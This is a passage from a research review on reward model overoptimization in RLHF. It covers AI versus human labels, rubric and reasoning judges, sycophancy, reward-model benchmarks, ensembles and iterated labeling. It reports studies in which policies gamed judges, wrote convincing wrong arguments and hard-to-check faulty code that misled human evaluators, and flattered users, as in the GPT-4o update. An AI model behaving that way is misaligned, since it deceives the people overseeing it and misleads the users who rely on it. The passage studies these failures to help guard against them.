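People preferred summaries from the policy trained on direct ratings over those from the policy trained with the small judge's reward model in 60% of head-to-head comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model becomes stale as the policy's responses shift during training. A judge that isn't trained on the policy's early responses avoids this problem, but it can still have blind spots, as Yue and Vance's experiment shows.

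Lee and colleagues compared finished policies rather than following quality as optimization increased, so their study doesn't show that AI labels withstand strong optimization as well as human labels do. Its tasks also suit an AI judge, since a judge can recognize a good summary from the text alone. The AI labels agreed with people 78% of the time, compared with 73% to 77% agreement among human labelers, but the 78% covers only pairs where the human label was confident. The researchers warn that AI labels may transfer the judge's biases to the policy, which may amplify them, and recommend trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

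### Checking the labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues built *Skywork-Reward-V2* on the hypothesis that open reward models are brittle mainly because their data are often narrow, synthetically labeled or poorly checked. Their remedy has two stages, the first of which ran for eight rounds and started from a small set of human-verified pairs.

In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs labeled by language models and tested it on the human-verified ones. They then searched for unchecked pairs similar to the verified ones, adding up to eight for each pair the reward model got wrong but only one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. Several language models labeled the new pairs, and the researchers combined their votes.

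In the second stage, the best reward model from the first stage checked tens of millions of pairs. Pairs whose existing label matched its prediction stayed, and language models relabeled the rest. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check. About 5 million pairs passed this check without new labels, because their original label matched the predictions of the second reward model and of either the language models or the best reward model.

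Liu and colleagues reran the first round in several versions and compared average benchmark scores to measure what each part contributed. Filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which may be within the noise of training. Human curation added 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labeled examples added 0.9 points at little extra cost.

Adding more pairs didn't make up for poor labels. In an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not improve the initial model, while training on checked pairs kept improving it. A preliminary reward model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million, already beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

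The final pipeline discarded 14 million of the 40 million pairs. Adding discarded pairs back with their labels reversed raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing random labels would have made no difference, so the improvement suggests that many of the original labels favored the wrong response, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

These results support careful checking more clearly than they support human labels over AI labels. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4, which is less than the 0.6-point difference that already existed between the sets of pairs used in the test. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a language model's notes on what a good response needed, and 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol, which let them use search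 engines and language models. Annotators with these tools produced much better labels than those without them, but the test didn't include an AI judge with the same tools.

The experiments also didn't isolate the effect of narrowness. The hypothesis combines narrow scope, synthetic labels and weak checking, but the researchers varied only the checking and the amount of data. They didn't hold label quality fixed while changing the range of prompts or subjects. Filtering can also change which kinds of pairs remain, so some of the gain could come from a better mix. The successful dataset relied on automatic checks for most of its 26 million pairs, so synthetic labels can work when a smaller amount of verified data guides them.

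### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric looks harder to exploit than a general question because the judge has to check specific requirements. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained policies against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the answers on the same criteria, without influencing training.

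Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept rising while the reward according to the frontier models leveled off. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and had no upward trend.

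Both judges made similar mistakes. They credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. Each type made up roughly a third of the errors, and training changed the number of errors much more than the share of each type.

Training can make a policy worse even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. After the policy was trained with the stronger judge on medical questions, frontier models using the rubric preferred it to the original policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

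The rubrics' weights probably explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Suppose a rubric for the bread question gives 5 points for explaining that starch recrystallizes, 2 for storage advice, 2 for mentioning freezing and 1 for making no false claims. A short, correct explanation earns 6 of the 10 points, while a long answer that covers all three topics but makes several false claims earns 9.

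*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic reward hacking" for responses that satisfy a rubric's wording but not its meaning. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that such repairs need to include penalties for undesirable content, although they didn't test different weights. They trained each configuration only once, and their evaluators, with or without the rubric, were language models that may share some of the training judges' errors.

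### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the gold-model design to generative judges. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave responses to a wide range of instructions a score from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scored responses, some to give only the score and others to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well. The researchers then optimized policies against each judge by reinforcement learning.

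Policies trained with the score-only judges overoptimized, even when the judges had as many as 14 billion parameters. Giving score-only judges rubrics written by the gold judge didn't produce strong policies either. But a Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters received high scores from both that judge and the gold judge.

When the researchers read the policy's responses, they found that it had learned a systematic way to persuade judges that it had responded well without doing what the user asked. Its result would still count as a success by the usual standard of these experiments. The same responses also persuaded a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a public benchmark, where the policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models.

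The gold judge thus had weaknesses that a much smaller policy could exploit without training against it directly. The reasoning judges may have learned some of these weaknesses by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. A rising gold score therefore shows improvement only if the policy's responses don't exploit the gold judge's weaknesses. Ordinary tests of the judges gave little warning, because score-only and reasoning judges trained on the gold judge's labels agreed with it almost equally often.

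### Competing for a simulated audience

An AI judge can also stand in for an audience instead of a labeler. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or news event. El and Zou fine-tuned the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

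This study trained no reward model, so it isn't an example of reward model overoptimization in the strict sense, but it does show the effect of selecting text by synthetic preferences alone. The selection was mild. The best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of only 0.19 nats for picking the better of two samples, although fine-tuning on the winners may move a policy further. The next table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with the second method.

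| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behavior on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

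Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. For instance, one Qwen post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of the reported 78, and a sales pitch invented a silicone case. The exception was Llama's social media disinformation, which fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular.

The study's best-known figures can give an exaggerated impression. IBM Think, IBM's news site, repeated the abstract's statement that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but the two come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

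El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after training. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. In this case, the AI judge predicted people's choices well, and human labelers would probably have led to similar pitches. El and Zou asked participants which description would make them more likely to buy the product, not which one was accurate.

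## Human approval and intended values

Replacing AI judges with people can keep the judges' mistakes out of reward models, but how well this works depends on how closely people's labels match the intended values. Suppose a user writes that he walked out of a quarrel with his sister over their mother's care, and asks whether he was right. One answer reassures him, and the other asks what his sister wanted. A rater in a hurry may choose the reassuring answer. With more time and more knowledge of such disputes, the same rater might notice that it ignores the sister's side and choose the other. The user may need advice that helps him make peace with his sister, whichever answer he would enjoy more. People also disagree about how much adult children owe their parents, so an answer that one community accepts may offend another.

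A preference label records only which response a rater chose. Human labels avoid the AI judge's errors, but the rater's choice can still differ from their considered judgment, from what the user needs, and from what a varied population would accept.

### Raters who favor agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts justify. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined whether human labels encourage it, using 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic published. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model given only these features correctly predicted the human label for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained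 on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, although raters also favored truthful answers.

No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimization can magnify a preference that small, as it does with lists and jargon. If answers that side with the user have a 56% chance of winning, the exact optimum under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 raises their share from 20% to 74%.

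Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. They wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared the model's scores for replies that convincingly agreed with the user and replies that corrected the mistake. The reward model scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

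This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 samples and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up. However, the mistaken beliefs weren't the crowdworkers' own, so they erred because the replies persuaded them, not because they wanted to be flattered.

Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling against the Claude 2 reward model made one policy less likely to repeat a user's mistakes, but Claude 2 became more likely to repeat them during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so human preference labels can't be its only source.

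Agreeing with the user is also often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took three sets of human comparisons and separated cases where the user's claim was valid from cases where it wasn't. They used a language model to score how much each response agreed with the user. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

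| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | Users of the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, raters favored agreement more when a factual claim was valid than they did overall, which weakens the explanation that people reward flattery everywhere. Arena users, however, favored agreement most when a moral claim was invalid. The datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their raters, and some cells may hold little more than 100 comparisons, so this contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the raters.

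A reward model trained on flawless labels could still learn to reward sycophancy if the users in the training prompts are nearly always right, because agreement then correlates with correctness, just as length often correlates with quality. This problem comes from the prompts' limited coverage, so it can occur no matter who supplied the labels.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Raters might approve of wrong answers because they lack the time to check them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training rewards such approval. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming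 task, evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on untimed evaluations | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | The two simplest unit tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

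Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the second, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. The evaluators weren't careless, since they earned more for correct verdicts, used the full three minutes on the reading task, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original policy's.

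The original policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent, and the invented evidence was more convincing. The trained policy's incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the original policy's program passed 58.3% but was easier to recognize as wrong.

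When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the policy became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, so the flaws in the reward were the likely cause. On the reading task, wrong answers became more convincing by about the same amount under both reward models, which shows that removing the time limit from training labels isn't always enough. The experiments used small policies and only two tasks, and the programming reward imitated quick human checks rather than coming from a trained reward model.

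The study also makes clear what an experiment with a gold model cannot measure. The distance between intended values and the proxy reward has two parts:

intended value − proxy reward = (intended value − label standard) + (label standard − proxy reward).

Gao and colleagues measured only the second part, because using a gold model sets the first to zero. In Wen and colleagues' study, human approval replaces the gold score, and it rose in all three settings. Anyone who measured only approval would have counted all three as successes. Answers can therefore get no better, or even get worse, by the standard people intended while the gold score never falls.

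### What users like and what they need

Users know their own situation better than a hired rater does, so their ratings might better reflect their needs. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this for advice about personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Some participants received replies that endorsed their behavior, and others received replies that disapproved.

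Participants who received endorsement rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return with similar questions. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and 10% to 28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who received endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. A warmer or more neutral tone didn't change these effects on judgment, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from an AI.

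The evidence of harm is strongest in the imagined conflicts, where outside judges had found the person at fault. In the live conversations, nobody established who was right, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The study had no neutral replies for comparison, all participants lived in the United States, and the researchers didn't train a reward model on the ratings. Still, the replies that left people less willing to make amends got higher ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings would probably learn to favor them.

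Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude and reports that users gave favorable ratings, at least in the short term, to conversations with the potential to disempower them. The ratings apply to whole conversations and don't show how users would have rated different replies. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said that developers deliberately trained sycophantic behavior after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

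Developers can look for signals of longer-term satisfaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emojis that users attach to responses, partly because they correlate with measures such as whether users keep returning. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were also more willing to return to the assistant that endorsed them, so a signal that predicts return visits could also reward endorsing users.

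### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

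The ratings came from real users of ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Few preference datasets could draw on a wider range of prompts and subjects. But the ratings measured something narrow, because a thumbs-up records a reaction to one response and not how the advice worked out. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

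OpenAI's tests before the launch had the same weakness. It gave the update to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing model. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and chose to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

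OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company published no experiment that separated the effects of these changes. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but how much is unknown.

### When raters disagree

Raters disagree even about questions that have a right answer. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts was only 0.63. More time and better tools should reduce disagreement about such questions, but they wouldn't resolve disagreement about values, such as what adult children owe their parents.

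Suppose there are three possible answers to the user's question about the quarrel. Answer A tells him to put himself first, answer B tells him to put his mother first, and answer C helps him weigh both. Sixty percent of raters rank the answers A, C, B. The other 40% rank them B, C, A and consider A unacceptable. Everyone would accept C. In pairwise labels, however, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so the reward model ranks A first. If the three answers start out equally likely, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 gives A about 93% of the time and C about 6%.

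More labels from the same population would only make the 60% figure more precise, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the rater would find the rejected one acceptable. The result also depends on which raters the developer recruits. If 60% of raters in another country held the minority's view, a reward model trained on their labels would rank B first.

A developer could adapt the policy to each user instead of choosing a single answer for everyone. In its statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality can't suit all users and promised them more control. But personalization can bring back the original problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of a different person had little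 effect. The users were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Better labels and written principles

The case for human labels is stronger when raters work under good conditions. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments, annotators with search engines and language models improved the reward model far more than annotators who saw only the conversation. For the reading task in Wen and colleagues' study, three to five human evaluators without a time limit determined each correct answer. Time, tools and guidance can therefore bring a label much closer to the rater's considered judgment. They are less useful for establishing what a user needs, which may become clear only after the conversation, and they don't determine whose values should count.

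Written principles can express aims that quick ratings miss, and Constitutional AI shows one way to turn those principles into labels. Sharma and colleagues found that a simple instruction can also help. Before each conversation they gave the Claude 2 reward model, they added a user's request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement. Best-of-n then selected more truthful responses without any new labels, but it still did much worse than it did with a selector that always preferred truthful responses.

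A principle has no effect unless developers build it into the reward or the tests. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update passed review.

The wording of grading rubrics matters too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for 20 desirable values. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained 3-billion-parameter policies with AI judges that followed these rubrics. The policies agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for policies trained on rubrics that favored the opposite values. The researchers had selected values likely to encourage agreement, and 20 values chosen at random had no consistent effect.

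## Testing a reward model and limiting the pressure on it

Even a reward model trained on careful human labels is a proxy, so its developer needs to know how much optimization it can withstand. The usual test is accuracy on held-out preference pairs. This test is easy to run because the same pairs work for every reward model, but their responses rarely come from the policy the developer will train.

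### Accuracy and the results of optimization

RewardBench, long the standard accuracy test, covers chat, safety and reasoning. While developing Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer benchmarks. The scores were positively correlated overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, the average on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes hardly changed. The table gives five examples, with averages calculated from Liu and colleagues' detailed results on six newer benchmarks.

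| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of six newer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 65.1 |
| LDL-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | 95.0 | 67.0 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1 | 70.2 |

The model with the lowest RewardBench score has the second-highest average on the newer tests, but it is Liu and colleagues' own model, and they chose those tests. Among the other four models, the average rises with the RewardBench score, but not in proportion. The last two models differ by 0.1 points on RewardBench and by 3.2 points on the newer tests.

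One reason may be that developers have been selecting models for their RewardBench scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor, on which leading models score about 20 points lower. Scores on the two tests agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those the researchers had trained, which the researchers take as a possible sign that developers had been targeting the original test.

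They also checked whether their benchmark predicts the results of optimization. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from the same policy, on seven evaluations that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the reward models' choices, and so accounted for about three quarters of the variation in quality. That is a strong result, but the optimization was mild, since best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the original policy.

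The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against 17 of the reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same final average, close to the 60.3 that the same starting policy reached with DPO.

Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy didn't match. Some of the highest-scoring reward models were built on a different version of Llama from the policy and often failed to improve it at all. Results also fell under a prompt shift, where the policy trained on a different collection of prompts from the reward model. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend that developers apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the finished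 model.

Even these experiments provide little evidence of how a reward model performs under optimization pressure, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint of each training run. A reward model that produced a good policy and then ruined it with further training would look as good as one whose policy stayed good.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies, and accuracy alone didn't fully reflect overoptimization. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one explanation. Reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the current policy's responses to the training prompts, so accuracy on other responses can be misleading.

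Malik and colleagues report that the same work found that the spread of the scores also matters. Suppose two reward models have perfect accuracy, both ranking a good response above a bad one, but the first separates them by 0.01 points and the second by 1 point. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the exact optimum multiplies the good response's probability relative to the bad one's by about 1.11 with the first model and about 22,000 with the second. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) similarly warns that accuracy benchmarks can hide poor calibration, and suggests that this is partly why they are only weakly related to training results.

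### Measuring the whole curve

Some researchers have tried to judge reward models by what happens as optimization increases. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect reliability, and bases its metric, RETA, on the curve of quality under best-of-n. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences, reports that its scores correlate with policy quality better than other benchmarks' scores do, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

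A best-of-n curve needs fewer samples than one might expect, because a single pool of N responses gives an estimate for every n up to N. The tester sorts the pool from the lowest to the highest proxy score. In a random subset of n responses, the response at position i is the top scorer with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The true qualities, weighted by these probabilities, give the expected quality of best-of-n.

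Suppose four responses, in order of rising proxy score, have true qualities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The reward model ranks the first three correctly but gives the worst response the highest score. If we draw responses without replacement and keep the one with the highest proxy score, average quality rises slightly from 0.425 with one draw to 0.433 with two, then falls to 0.30 with three and 0.10 with four. The model ranks three of the six possible pairs correctly, so its pair accuracy is 50%, the same as that of many models for which average quality never falls as the number of draws grows.

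Plotting the curve requires a true quality score for every response in the pool. These scores are easy to get in mathematics or from a gold reward model, but expensive to get from human judges. The curve also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which can produce responses that the starting policy would almost never write.

### What a better test contains

A test for overoptimization should include responses selected for their high reward-model scores. In the earlier example, where one response in 1,000 was worthless but had the top score, a test on 200 random pairs would usually miss the error. If the developer draws 100 responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, that response is worthless 9.5% of the time. A person who reads the top-scoring response to each of 30 such prompts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one worthless response. Generating the 3,000 responses is cheap,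 and the developer pays for only 30 judgments.

The prompts should also be new. About 70% of those in RewardBench 2 are unreleased requests that people typed to a chatbot, and the researchers checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations. If the preference data covered few subjects, the developer also needs prompts from the missing subjects and a separate result for each subject, because an overall average can hide a failure on one that makes up a small part of the test.

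Pairs in which the wrong answer has the better style, such as the hard pairs in RM-Bench, show whether a reward model relies on length or layout. RewardBench 2 also includes questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct ones. If "green" scored far above "red", optimization would teach the policy to answer "green" every time.

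The judgments should come from people who didn't supply the training labels, because a test that reuses the original labelers or AI judge will share their errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

A second reward model is a cheaper but weaker substitute. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each part. They optimized a policy against the first model and used the second only for testing. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's score kept rising on the first model but stopped improving on the second. But both halves came from the same dataset, so any spurious feature in one was probably also in the other. Both models would then have rewarded that feature, and the test would not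 have revealed the error.

### Ensembles with conservative scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If the members make different mistakes, their disagreement can be a sign that a high score is unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are conservative because they lower a response's score when the members disagree. The table gives an example with five members and a multiple of one half.

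| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bad, overrated by one member | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Bad, overrated by all members | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The mean ranks the second response above the good one. The two conservative scores correct this, but no combination can correct the third row.

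Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label responses to 46,000 prompts. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same pairs. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments the researchers reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

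In the best-of-n experiments, n went up to 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models ended with about 30% more gold reward than single reward models when the labels were correct, and about 75% more when a quarter of the labels were reversed. Optimizing either conservative score did not lead to overoptimization, but optimizing the plain mean did when labels were reversed.

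In reinforcement learning, conservative scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the remaining overoptimization without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was clearly worse. The benefit persisted with larger reward models and more data.

These results come from tests with random label errors, the kind an ensemble handles best. Members with different seeds can fit the noise differently, and their disagreement then reveals it. A judge that always prefers longer answers would give every member the same error, so they would not disagree about it.

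In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models with human labels. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out pairs similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time.

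Reward models that shared a pretraining run were too similar to be useful checks on one another. When one of them chose a response, the others rated it more highly than reward models from other runs did, and larger models had the same problem. So ensembles of models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single models. But independent pretraining is expensive, and most developers start from a model someone else trained.

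Scores also need a correction before they are combined. Under the usual training loss, a model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing the loss, so the lowest score in an ensemble might just come from the member with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. Even with this penalty, they found that taking the lowest score generally did worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

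Ensembles of reward models did not prevent some failures because all the members made the same error. Policies optimized for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those optimized for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and dialogue policies overused formulaic answer formats.

Shared errors matter most when every ensemble member has learned from the same narrow pairs. In the earlier example of informativeness and length, the training pairs determined only the sum of the two weights, which was 2. Five members trained from the same pretrained model might all give length a weight between 1.5 and 1.7, leaving 0.3 to 0.5 for informativeness. If one response were one unit more informative than another but one unit shorter, every member would score it 1.0 to 1.4 points lower. The members would nearly agree, even though the training data contain no evidence about this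 comparison.

An ensemble includes only the few sets of weights that training produced, whereas Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimate takes into account every set that fits the labels reasonably well. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the score for an unfamiliar kind of response is right, though disagreement is still a reason for caution.

### New labels for the current policy

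A more direct remedy for response shift is to collect labels on the policy's current responses. The developer trains a reward model, optimizes the policy for a while, gathers new comparisons of its responses, and trains the reward model again. The training data then includes responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict how much this would help. As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are the fitted constants. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each round starts afresh with the same constants, the total gain in gold reward is

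k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The added term, βd log k, is the predicted benefit of new labels. With the earlier illustrative values, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, one round to 100 nats gains 0.39, while four rounds over the same distance would gain 3.2.

That is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, each round can repeat the full gain of the first, so the peak gain from four rounds can be four times the peak gain from one. Real policies should have less left to gain after each round. Gao and colleagues caution that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. They also note that new labels don't reduce the loss from ordinary noise, which α captures.

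*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with a gold reward model. Its policy had 410 million parameters, its main reward models had 70 million, and each round added labels for 1,000 instructions. It compared ways of using the data, reward models and policies from earlier rounds.

The best method trained each new reward model on the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original weights. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Training only on the newest labels, or on a fixed-size sample of all labels, also helped, but less. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

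Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly because new labels usually didn't repair a policy that had overoptimized. In the runs that always continued from the latest policy, the average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a blend of the policy's earlier and later weights did better, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

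This is evidence against Gao and colleagues' prediction, which depends on each round adding distance to the last. The test isn't decisive, because Wolf and colleagues ran each round for a fixed 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty, and shorter rounds might have stopped before the damage occurred. Their results still suggest that developers should keep the original policy and all the old labels.

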